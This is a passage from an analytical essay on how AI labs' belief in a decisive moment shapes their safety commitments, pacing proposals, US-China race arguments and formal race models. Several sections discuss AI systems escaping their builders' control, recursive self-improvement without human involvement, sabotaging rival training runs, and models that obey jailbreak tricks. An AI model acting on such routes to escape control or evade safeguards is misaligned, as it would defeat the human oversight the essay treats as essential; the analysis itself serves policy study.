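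Stepping aside had also become far more expensive. In 2018 it would have disappointed some of OpenAI's donors, but by 2026 the company had signed enormous contracts for computing power and would still owe its suppliers if it stopped competing.

In its February 2023 strategy, OpenAI still cited the clause, which it described as assisting other organisations "instead of racing with them". The company published new principles in April 2026, and in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, Desmarais (2026) found no mention of stepping aside. OpenAI now expected that it might have to work with governments and other labs to solve serious problems "before proceeding further". That could amount to a joint pause, which suits closely matched labs better than the old clause did, but OpenAI did not specify what would trigger it. The omission did not formally withdraw the clause, and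 the Charter appears to have stayed on OpenAI's website.

### A merger without a trigger

After dismissing Altman on November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board approached Amodei about replacing him and merging the company with Anthropic, a safety-minded rival, according to press reports at the time. The board did not propose the merger on the grounds that Anthropic was ahead, and Amodei declined.

Sutskever, then a director, described the talks in a 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit. He didn't know which side had approached the other first, but he remembered a call with Anthropic's leaders that weekend. He was unhappy about the idea, while the other directors were more favourable. The talks ended after Anthropic raised practical obstacles. He also recalled that Helen Toner, another director, had said that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. Her remark sounded extreme but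 had some basis in the Charter, where OpenAI had promised to consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to build safe AGI.

Anthropic had no model clearly better than GPT-4, so the merger would have put the leading lab under the management of one that was behind, the reverse of what the Charter describes. The episode still shows that the clause is hard to apply, because a board can vote to assist a rival but can't make its researchers work for one. If OpenAI's staff had carried out their threat to follow Altman to Microsoft, the merger would have replaced one competitor with another made up of mostly the same people.

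### Plans for the last stretch

Hassabis had a gentler plan, in which nobody would have to give up the lead. In a 2022 episode of DeepMind's own podcast, he suggested that as AGI approached, developers might pause making their systems stronger and bring in leading scientists and mathematicians to analyse them in minute detail. This revived his idea of a secluded research centre, but postponed it until the end of the project. The advantage of waiting is that the scientists would have a nearly finished system to study.

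But somebody has to declare that the end is near, and rivals have to pause too. Hassabis came close to declaring it in August 2026, but by early December he had not announced such a gathering. On November 29, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for the latest leap in its Gemini models, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that a day later Hassabis endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep AI under human control. He now seems to expect governments to convene the gathering.

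In July 2023 OpenAI set up the Superalignment team under Sutskever and Jan Leike, and gave it four years to work out how to control superintelligence. The team planned to build an automated researcher, roughly as able as a person, that would do most of the work of aligning stronger systems. The plan depended on the gap between human-level AI and superintelligence being long enough for the automated researcher to finish. If the gap lasted only a few weeks, the team would have had to trust the researcher's answers with almost no checking.

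OpenAI promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date", which is a fixed amount, not a fifth of the company's computing power as it grows. If OpenAI's total tripled every year, the team's share would fall below 7 percent after one year and to about 2 percent after two. The team reportedly never received even that amount. When Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team that month, less than a year into its planned four. The lab had found other uses for the chips while the decisive moment still seemed years away, so the problem in this case was not that it misjudged the moment.

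### Thresholds instead of a moment

A lab does not need to recognise a single decisive moment if it divides the progress towards it into steps that tests can detect. Anthropic did this in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December with its Preparedness Framework. Under both, the company names dangerous abilities in advance, such as giving substantial help to someone with basic training who wants to make a biological weapon, and tests new models for them. If a model has one of these abilities, the company must have stricter safeguards in place before releasing the model or, for the most dangerous abilities, before developing it further.

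Thresholds have changed what labs do without anyone having to agree that AGI had arrived. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with tighter security and new filters against help with biological weapons, because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them.

The ability most relevant to a fast takeoff, speeding up AI research, is harder to measure. One of Anthropic's thresholds is AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI improves. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on November 10, 2026, Anthropic told investors it had met this threshold, "based on what we expect from future models". A day earlier, Anthropic had published an assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet it, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the assessment was about one model, while the statement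 to investors was about the company's general direction. Relying on a forecast is sensible because a test that confirms the doubling afterwards gives no warning, but forecasting requires the judgement that thresholds were supposed to replace.

The company that makes this judgement can also tighten or loosen the rule without anyone else's consent. Anthropic describes its policy as a "voluntary framework" (Anthropic, 2023), and it issued three revised versions between late April and early July 2026.

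### When rivals don't follow

Both companies have also written down what they may do if a competitor ignores the danger. In 2023 Anthropic said it might loosen its rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024 it widened the exception to cover any developer that passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards and so put the world at serious risk. In that case, Anthropic wrote, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards," because it would then add little to the danger. It promised that if it did so, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

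In April 2025, OpenAI added a similar clause, under which it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". OpenAI reasoned that a rival's unprotected system raises the risk for everyone and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. If it did so, it said it would first confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

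This reasoning is fairly good for misuse, because a terrorist needs only one unprotected model and a second adds little risk. It is much weaker for loss of control, because each unsafe system is another chance for something to go wrong. If each system independently has a 5 percent chance of escaping its builders' control, the chance that at least one of two escapes is almost 10 percent. OpenAI's third condition should therefore rule out an adjustment in most loss-of-control cases, but OpenAI decides whether the condition is met. Two labs with such clauses could also each cite the other's last reduction in safeguards as grounds for its own.

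Anthropic went further in February 2026, with version 3.0 of its policy. It had previously promised to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In the new version, it separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It wrote that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, this "could result in a world that is less safe", because the least careful developers would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to TIME, Anthropic still promised to delay development if its leaders believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

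Kaplan's argument has some force, since a careful lab that stops alone gives up its influence and may barely slow the field. But the remaining promise depends on Anthropic knowing that it is ahead, and that is hard to know when rivals keep their best models private. If two labs are level and each believes the other may be slightly ahead, neither has to wait.

### Why Amodei wants to slow down now

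Seven months later, in his September essay, Amodei argued that the time to slow down had come. He had seen no good use for a pause in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them, but he calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how building AI can go well or badly. He thinks that delaying critical AI abilities by even a year or two could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers spent that time on alignment.

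AI's recent speed-up and the attack on Hugging Face changed his mind. By the time he recognised the moment, he feared a far worse attack within 6 to 12 months, which was less time than the year or two he hoped to gain.

Amodei's argument about 2023 also applies only to the study of models. Laws, inspectors and agreements between companies take years to set up, and working on them would have been useful even if the models were weak. He partly accepted this at the time, since he testified to the US Senate in favour of regulation in July 2023.

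In September he proposed three steps. First, labs would give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, much as bank supervisors work inside banks. Anthropic committed to this alone. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. He noted that some such agreements are legally difficult without government support, presumably because competitors who agree to hold back products can break competition law. The third step was coordination with authoritarian governments. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. On September 29 they signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

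In November Amodei turned the plan into an outline for legislation (summarised by Parekh, 2026, in *AI*). It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed testers could block training as well as release, and outside evaluators would work inside every lab. Companies could not go ahead with models that crossed set capability thresholds without matching gains in safety.

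The newest element was a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly stronger model to help build the next one. This would delay the company's research by less than the full wait, because it could keep using its previous model in the meantime. If the new model makes research r times as fast as the old one does, a wait of W days sets the company back by W × (1 − 1/r) days. A 90-day wait sets it back about 8 days if the new model speeds research up by 10 percent, and 45 days if it doubles the speed. So the rule would slow the field most when a new model is a big improvement, which is when a pause would be most useful.

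Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, alongside a postponement of its next training run. By the same formula, this sets Anthropic back one to seven days. Amodei wants a law for the rest because "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". In February, Anthropic had stopped promising to follow a similar rule alone. Asking Congress to impose one on every frontier lab is consistent with that decision, because no lab would lose its place in the race if all of them were bound.

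But Anthropic also has a commercial incentive to pursue recursive self-improvement. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) interprets the company's October filing for its stock-market listing as saying that recursive self-improvement is its core plan and that it will lose to its rivals without it. This plan is compatible with Amodei's position, because he opposes only "full" self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human involvement or understanding. Anthropic therefore has a strong interest in which kinds of self-improvement the law restricts.

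Altman and Brockman published their own proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Amodei's second essay. They argued that competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power, but that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They wanted "evolving limits", with labs demonstrating adequate safeguards before passing each new threshold. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since a lab could fail to demonstrate its safeguards, but limits that move up with each demonstration set no point at which progress should stop.

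### Too weak, or too convenient

Häggström thinks Amodei is offering far too little. In reply to the September essay, he compared the race to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour, with Amodei proposing to slow to 50. After the November essay, he thought 85 would have been a more accurate figure. His estimate that six waits of 14 days would gain 12 weeks was deliberately generous, because he assumed no progress would happen while Anthropic waited. If each new model doubles the speed of research, the gain is closer to six weeks.

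Häggström also objects to Amodei's refusal to adopt the longer waits unless competitors must do the same. He argues that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever others do. He wants labs to stop unilaterally and raise awareness, a position that Scott Alexander has argued against. Amodei does not accept the premise. He believes that safe AI is possible, and he wrote in November that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. He gave no test for that, so this promise also depends on Anthropic recognising the moment.

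In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubts for a different reason that the strategy is worth its downsides. He argues that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race towards superintelligence as well as a race to the top, and he considers its "top" woefully inadequate.

David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's science and technology council, attacked the plan from the opposite side. He called it "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's largest companies shape the rules to suit themselves. He argued that audits and evaluators are fixed costs that big labs can absorb but that would not work for the many small custom models businesses use. Amodei's plan applies only to frontier companies, which largely answers the complaint about small models. But a start-up trying to reach the frontier would still face those costs just as it became a threat to Anthropic.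 Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, favours regulation but distrusts Amodei as its advocate, because Anthropic is currently winning the race whose pace he wants to help set.

Sacks had already told the labs in September to slow down if they wanted to, without asking for anything in return. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks would rely on product liability instead of a system of approvals. He told CBS News that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic". Häggström, unlike Sacks, expects a catastrophe, but both ask why companies that believe their own warnings need a law before they slow down.

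Amodei answers that a lab acting alone mostly loses its place. He wants to keep liability but considers it insufficient. For the largest risks he is surely right, because a company can't pay more in damages than it owns. His answer still leaves the timing to Congress. Eleven weeks after his first essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement.

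## The same belief applied to the United States and China

In most debates about pacing AI, someone now objects that a law passed by Congress could slow every American lab without slowing any Chinese ones. This objection appeared inside the labs in 2017, about two years after OpenAI's founders began to worry about Google.

### From Google to Beijing

On July 21, 2017, Musk sent Brockman and Sutskever a *New York Times* article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop," he wrote, adding that this might be another reason to change course. According to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Brockman replied "100% agreed". He proposed keeping the nonprofit until the end of the year, starting a company for research and hardware in 2018, and eventually moving to a "Government project (when: ??)".

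Musk was worried about theft, and his email doesn't mention a Chinese lab reaching AGI on its own. Theft is a good reason for better security, and perhaps for government protection, but a poor one for turning a nonprofit into a company. The founders already had a reason to do that because they lacked money for computers. Eight days earlier, Brockman had reported that Musk thought a nonprofit might no longer be the right structure, and Musk's email described China as "another" reason.

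DeepMind made a similar argument to its owner, Alphabet, in 2018, while its founders were still negotiating for independence. Its presentation to Alphabet's board quoted Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. The quotation conveyed the belief in a decisive moment to directors who had never read Bostrom, but it was a risky choice for a lab that wanted more freedom from its owner.

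In 1993, before the labs existed, Vinge argued that the military and economic advantages of AI would stop governments from banning it. But Altman named Google as the rival in his founding email of May 2015, and fear of China played no visible part in the founding of either DeepMind or OpenAI. That fear became useful later, when labs that were already competing needed larger sponsors.

### The case for an American lead

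Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for applying this belief to nations in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. His main example was the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition had technology 20 to 30 years ahead and won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 31 tanks and destroying more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner thought superintelligence could compress a century of military invention into less than a decade. At that rate, a lead of two or three years would equal the coalition's technological advantage, and might be enough to find and destroy a rival's nuclear weapons. If the takeoff was very fast, a lead of a few months might be enough.

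He wrote about what would happen "once the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] wakes up to AGI", and did not say that China was already racing. China could then build power stations faster than the United States, having added roughly as much electricity capacity in a decade as America has in total. It could also steal the algorithms from badly guarded American labs.

Aschenbrenner also wanted the United States to have a lead for safety reasons. He expected that developers might have to stop for six months in the middle of the takeoff, and a country only two months ahead would lose its lead if it did. He thought a treaty was "fanciful", because any government that took the danger seriously would also see how much there was to gain.

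A country's lead in AI gives its labs time to pause only if they stop competing with one another. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were level, so even a two-year lead over China would not have let either of them pause alone. A single national project would solve that problem, and the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed one in November 2024. The first of its 32 recommendations was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, according to MeriTalk. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. The commission's report is almost 800 pages long but mentions AGI only where it recommends building it, and it gives no evidence for Helberg's claim.

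Amodei preferred a coalition of democracies. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes an October 2024 essay in which he wanted the coalition to use AI for "robust military superiority" and hoped for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the year the Soviet Union fell. Early in 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released strong new models, he called American limits on chip exports "even more existentially important than they were a week ago". He told ChinaTalk that one Chinese company had now joined the three to five American ones at or near the frontier. In a January 2026 essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he wrote, "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me." He ranked AI companies, one of which he heads, as the next tier of risk.

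Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) sets out the policy most fully. Anthropic wanted the United States to tighten its chip controls and stop Chinese labs from "distilling" American models, which means training their own models on the American models' answers. It thought democracies could then lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. If capability doubles every four months, that lead makes the leader 8 to 64 times as capable.

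Anthropic objected to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good, while Anthropic expected a continuing contest. But it thought people would probably look back on 2026 as America's "breakaway opportunity", and argued that more computing power leads to better algorithms and then to "a durable lead in AI itself". This is a weaker form of the belief in a decisive moment, since it replaces a final victory with a short period in which the leader sets the terms.

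In the essay that proposed pacing American labs, Amodei had argued by September 2026 that democracies could slow down only by as much as they were ahead of Chinese projects. He warned that those projects would neglect alignment and, if they survived that, could "militarily dominate democracies". The best Chinese open-weight model was only about three months behind, and Amodei hoped to gain a year or two, so tighter export controls would have to make up the difference. His support for those controls is therefore more consistent with his wish to slow down than it first seems.

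His limit may be too strict, though. If Chinese labs stay close by distilling American models, as Anthropic says, a slowdown in American labs would slow them too. They could catch up by copying, but to pull ahead they would have to do the research themselves, with far fewer chips.

### Who uses the argument

People have used the China argument to support different policies. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes technology leaders making the argument in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. The investor Marc Andreessen used it against safety regulation, writing that the greatest risk of AI was that China would win global dominance. The commission used it to ask for public money. Anthropic uses it to ask for export controls, which would also hold back the Chinese companies whose cheap models compete with its own.

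The argument could still be true, and Anthropic has supported regulation that burdens Anthropic itself. But an argument that can justify whatever its user already wanted needs independent evidence. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* more sharply criticizes Amodei for listing swarms of armed drones and total state surveillance among AI's dangers, then citing China as part of the reason his company must help the American government.

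### Why a bid for dominance might fail

In March 2025, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. The paper accepts that sole possession of superintelligence could give one state a "strategic monopoly", and argues that rivals would therefore act if another state tried to build it.

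"Superintelligence Strategy" called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. A threatened state could begin by spying, then have hackers or extorted insiders quietly corrupt a training run, then attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, and as a last resort use missiles. Burying the data centre would take three to five times as long as building it above ground and would not keep out hackers or disloyal staff. The commission's proposed Manhattan Project would be especially exposed, because satellites could see a compound in the American desert and many of the top researchers it needed would be Chinese nationals.

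Hendrycks and colleagues also feared that officials in a race would revive the slogan "better dead than red" and accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI. For comparison, they cited the physicist Arthur Compton, who would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. Brockman had urged the reverse of that slogan in 2018, when the feared winner was only Google.

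Around Trump's inauguration that January, Wang had published a letter urging America to win the AI race. The letter is compatible with his later position if "winning" means having more chips and better drones without seeking a monopoly. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that kind of competition, along with export controls. But Chinese leaders may find it hard to tell a rival that wants to stay ahead from one that wants to dominate, particularly when private companies say openly that they are building superintelligence.

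Deterrence also depends on rivals seeing a dangerous project coming and agreeing on when it has gone too far. If the decisive step is an ordinary-looking research run in a commercial data centre, they might strike too late or strike something harmless.

Katzke and Futerman argue that the case for racing undermines itself. It assumes that superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care most about their own survival. If so, China would have good reason to attack an American project before it was finished. The advantage would also have to arrive very suddenly, or others could keep up, and developers are most likely to lose control during a sudden jump. Finally, whoever controlled a system able to defeat China's army could also overpower American courts and voters, which is the same worry Sutskever and Brockman had about Musk.

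A supporter of racing can reply that all this is regrettable but that the other side will race anyway. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the US government thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe and that holding back carries a 20 percent risk that China builds it instead. If the government puts national survival first, it will build. If an agreement cut the risk of China building superintelligence to 5 percent, the same government would hold back.

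They therefore describe the situation as a "trust dilemma", in which each side prefers restraint as long as it expects restraint from the other. In their illustrative scores, both sides get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one side races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Under these scores, holding back is the better choice whenever the other side has more than a one-in-nine chance of doing the same, so even inspections that are far from perfect could be enough to support restraint.

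That result depends heavily on the score of 2 for a solitary victory. Katzke and Futerman score it low because they think it would probably end in war, loss of control or tyranny. At a score of 9, each side would have to be more than 50 percent sure of the other's restraint before it made sense to hold back. Above 10, racing would always be the better choice, and the game would become the prisoner's dilemma that they reject. Aschenbrenner and Amodei would presumably choose a higher score, because they thought an American lead could go well.

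Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about inspections because the largest data centres are visible from space and because, in 2024, they expected a superintelligence project to look different from ordinary commercial AI. The second reason has weakened because the companies now closest to superintelligence also sell chatbots and coding tools, and an inspector would struggle to separate the two kinds of work.

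### What China appears to want

The Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote in The Wire China in 2025 that "China does not appear to be racing towards AGI." He thinks the story of a race to a decisive advantage is a dangerous fiction, partly because acting on it could make it true.

China's 2017 AI plan, which alarmed Musk, partly supports his view. It aimed to make the country the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, with an industry worth one trillion yuan. These goals are ambitious, but they are goals for an industry and don't suggest anything like a single machine that would overturn the balance of power.

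Anthropic cites newer evidence both for and against the idea that China is racing to build superintelligence. Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips, the Chinese military is buying commercial models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, and talented Chinese labs are trying to reach the frontier. But the government's AI+ Initiative prioritizes using AI across the economy and the state, which looks more like a plan for gradual progress than a race to superintelligence. Anthropic also cites an analysis that Huawei would produce only 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. With so little computing power, China could hardly win a race that depended on chips, even if its leaders wanted to.

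Chinese companies can pursue AGI without the state making it a national priority, as American companies did for years, and a government's aims can change quickly, perhaps in response to American talk of eternal superiority. So Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim is a good reason to doubt that China was forcing America to race in 2024 or 2025, but it is weaker evidence about 2027.

Anthropic's worry about careless developers has better support. The company reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. When the American government tested models using a common trick for evading safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. These figures concern misuse, however, and provide little evidence about who would keep control of a superintelligence.

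### What it would mean to lead

*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) objects that Amodei's September essay warns of grave danger from a Chinese lead without making clear what that lead would let China do. The two countries might also lead in different areas, with America having the best model for mathematics and China having AI in more factories and vehicles. A lead matters militarily when it lasts longer than one model release and lets one side do something the other can't counter, such as disable its weapons through cyberattacks. Drones need minerals, factories and trained crews as well as AI.

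Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he finds a contradiction in warning that AI may escape human control and then assuming that it will obey whichever government gets it first. Amodei can partly answer this, since he also expects a careless Chinese project to run greater alignment risks, but he still has to explain why an American project hurrying to stay ahead would be safe enough.

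If Amodei is right about how much a lead is worth, a lead of 12 to 24 months would give America time to be careful, but China might think its own time to act was running out. A larger and more lasting lead would increase both America's room for caution and China's reason to attack. Bauschard cites a warning from FP Analytics that Beijing, if it believed American companies were close to AGI, might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt their work before the advantage became permanent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) likewise argues that a race makes a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

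### The talks of 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026. Their May talks in Beijing covered guardrails for AI but ended without a signed agreement, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). Altman was among the executives expected at Xi's state dinner in Washington that September. At that second summit, the two leaders agreed to set up an AI safety channel. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, they also agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

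If Xi now takes the term seriously, the awakening that Aschenbrenner predicted may have begun. By his reasoning, that should make a treaty harder to reach because both governments now see the prize, while Katzke and Futerman's reasoning suggests the opposite, since both also see the danger.

The third summit, in Shenzhen in November, gave some support to each. The leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without settling on a definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). In its account, China promised more cooperation on AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that both leaders wanted humans always involved in military decisions that use AI. Voice of America, however,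 found that no written statement from the talks included this.

Meanwhile, the competition continued. Washington had tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips days earlier, and China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) reports that Beijing threatened countermeasures. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that on November 19 Trump spoke against global regulation of AI while Xi called for joint work on its risks. Xi had an obvious interest in rules that might restrain the leading country, and Trump had an obvious interest in avoiding them.

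Anthropic sees no conflict between chip controls and talks, because it thinks China will negotiate more seriously with a country that is far ahead. But China could also negotiate less seriously, since a government has little reason to sign an agreement if it expects to fall further behind under it. Trump gave no details of the guardrails, so neither side has yet made a promise that the other could check.

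## How the belief changes the incentive to cut safety

A lab that believes in a decisive moment has a reason to cut safety work, because a rival might win, and a reason to do more of it, because whoever wins might lose control of the AI. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how a lab might trade off these two risks. The model, published in a journal in 2016, is the starting point for most later work on AI races.

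### Two teams and one prize

Each team in the model has a capability, c, for building AI and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is the team's "enmity". A team with an e of 0 values a rival's safe success as much as its own, while a team with an e of 1 considers it as bad as a disaster.

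Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety level s, the laggard can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below s − d. Winning that way is worth just under s − d to the laggard, because that is the chance its AI will work. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). So the laggard stays behind as long as s(1 − e) is at least s − d, which simplifies to s ≤ d/e.

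The leader chooses the highest safety level that still lets it win, which is its lead divided by the enmity (d/e), up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, that level is only 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If enmity falls to 0.5, the level rises to 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. If enmity is 0.2, the leader can take every precaution, and the chance of disaster is zero. The laggard never builds anything in these examples, but in the first two its willingness to cut corners forces the leader to do the same.

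### What the belief does to enmity

Enmity toward rival teams, e, is low for someone who sees AI as an ordinary industry, where losing mostly means smaller profits, and high for someone who expects the winner to rule permanently. OpenAI's founders feared that a DeepMind victory could mean an "AGI dictatorship", and a safe dictatorship may not seem much better than a disaster. The slogan "better dead than red" implies an e of at least 1. Brockman reversed it to "better red than dead", in effect asking people to keep e lower. Armstrong and colleagues mention teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory, but leave them out of the model.

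The e in the formula is the laggard's enmity. The leader's own enmity drops out because the leader only has to make overtaking unattractive to the laggard. Even a leader that would be happy to live under its rival's AI must therefore cut safety if it thinks the rival is terrified of losing.

A large lead lowers the risk because a lab that far behind would have to drop so many precautions to catch up that winning would be worth little. At an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.1 allows a safety level of only 0.2, while a lead of 0.5 allows full safety. This supports the founders who wanted to get far enough ahead to be careful. But the model takes the lead as given. If two labs race to build a lead and end up level, neither takes any precautions, and disaster is certain.

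Like Hendrycks and colleagues, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control. In the model, the risk easily reaches 10 percent. With an enmity of 1, the leader needs a lead of more than 0.9 to keep the risk below that level, but with an enmity of 0.3 it needs only 0.27.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the model to another remedy, in which AI firms commit to sharing extraordinary profits. This could reassure a lab that fears losing a market, but would do little to reassure one that fears the winner will become a dictator.

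### More teams and more information

To study races with more teams, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. A high µ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners, which always lowers the risk. They compare three cases: nobody knows any team's capability, each team knows only its own, or everybody knows everybody's. With an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

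| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous partly because the runner-up is likely to be closer to the leader. The average gap between the top two is 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability. More teams can then lower the risk, because only the weaker teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to win in a large field. With an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 6, the risk falls from about 2 percent with two teams to 0.5 percent with five.

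More surprisingly, the danger can increase when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows nothing about its position can't tell whether cutting safety would help it win, but two teams that know they are almost level can each see that a small cut might decide the race. Armstrong and colleagues say in their abstract that the danger increases the more teams know, but not all their results fit this. With enmity and µ both at 0.5, two teams face a 78 percent risk if each knows only its own capability and a 67 percent risk if both capabilities are public.

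### When a small lead might not win

In the original model, the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds chance, so a higher score only makes victory more likely. A parameter called decisiveness, m, determines how much more likely. As m grows without limit, the leader's safety level approaches d/e, its value in the original model. The original model is therefore the extreme case, in which the smallest lead guarantees victory.

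For two teams that know they are evenly matched, the equations of Emery-Xu and colleagues imply a safety level of 2/(m × e), capped at 1, where e is the teams' enmity and m sets how much an edge raises the chance of winning. If m is 2, a team with an edge of 0.1 wins 55 percent of the time, and even teams with an enmity of 1 take every precaution. If m is 8, a team with the same edge wins 69 percent of the time, and teams with an enmity of 1 choose a safety level of 0.25, compared with 0 in the original model.

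Belief in a decisive moment raises both m and e. A lab that expects a small lead to keep growing will act as if m is high, and a lab that expects the winner to rule permanently will have a high e. Safety depends on the product of the two, so a rise in one makes the other more harmful. A lab that thinks the race is mostly luck therefore has little reason to skip tests, however much it dreads losing.

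In the newer model, enmity still makes the race more dangerous under all three assumptions about information. A race in which teams know nobody's capability, including their own, is also still at least as safe as one in which each team knows only its own. But making every team's capability public can now make the race either safer or more dangerous. In the main example of Emery-Xu and colleagues, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge if m is below about 6 and more dangerous if m is higher. Teams can cut safety less when they learn that the gap between them is wide, but they cut it more when they learn that they are level. Making capabilities public is therefore most dangerous in the kind of race that believers in a decisive moment expect.

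Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a race in which the loser's experiments, like the winner's, can cause a disaster. Both sides then take fewer precautions, because each bears the whole burden of its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit. This version is probably closer to real AI development, where several labs run dangerous systems at once.

The benefit of a large lead is less robust. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that can deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe. A laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, uses the risky version only if it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise the results as showing that a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high, plausibly because a desperate laggard with no safe way to win may as well gamble. A lab that gets far ahead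 while its rivals expect it to rule the world may therefore gain less room for caution than Armstrong's formula suggests.

The result on the number of competitors has some independent support. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports a finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that splitting an industry into more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

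### Why fear of disaster can restrain a race

The original model sets the value of a disaster at 0, which hides an effect that works in the opposite direction. Suppose a team values its own win at W, a rival's safe win at R and a disaster at X. Its enmity is then (W − R)/(W − X), so a greater fear of disaster (a lower X) reduces enmity.

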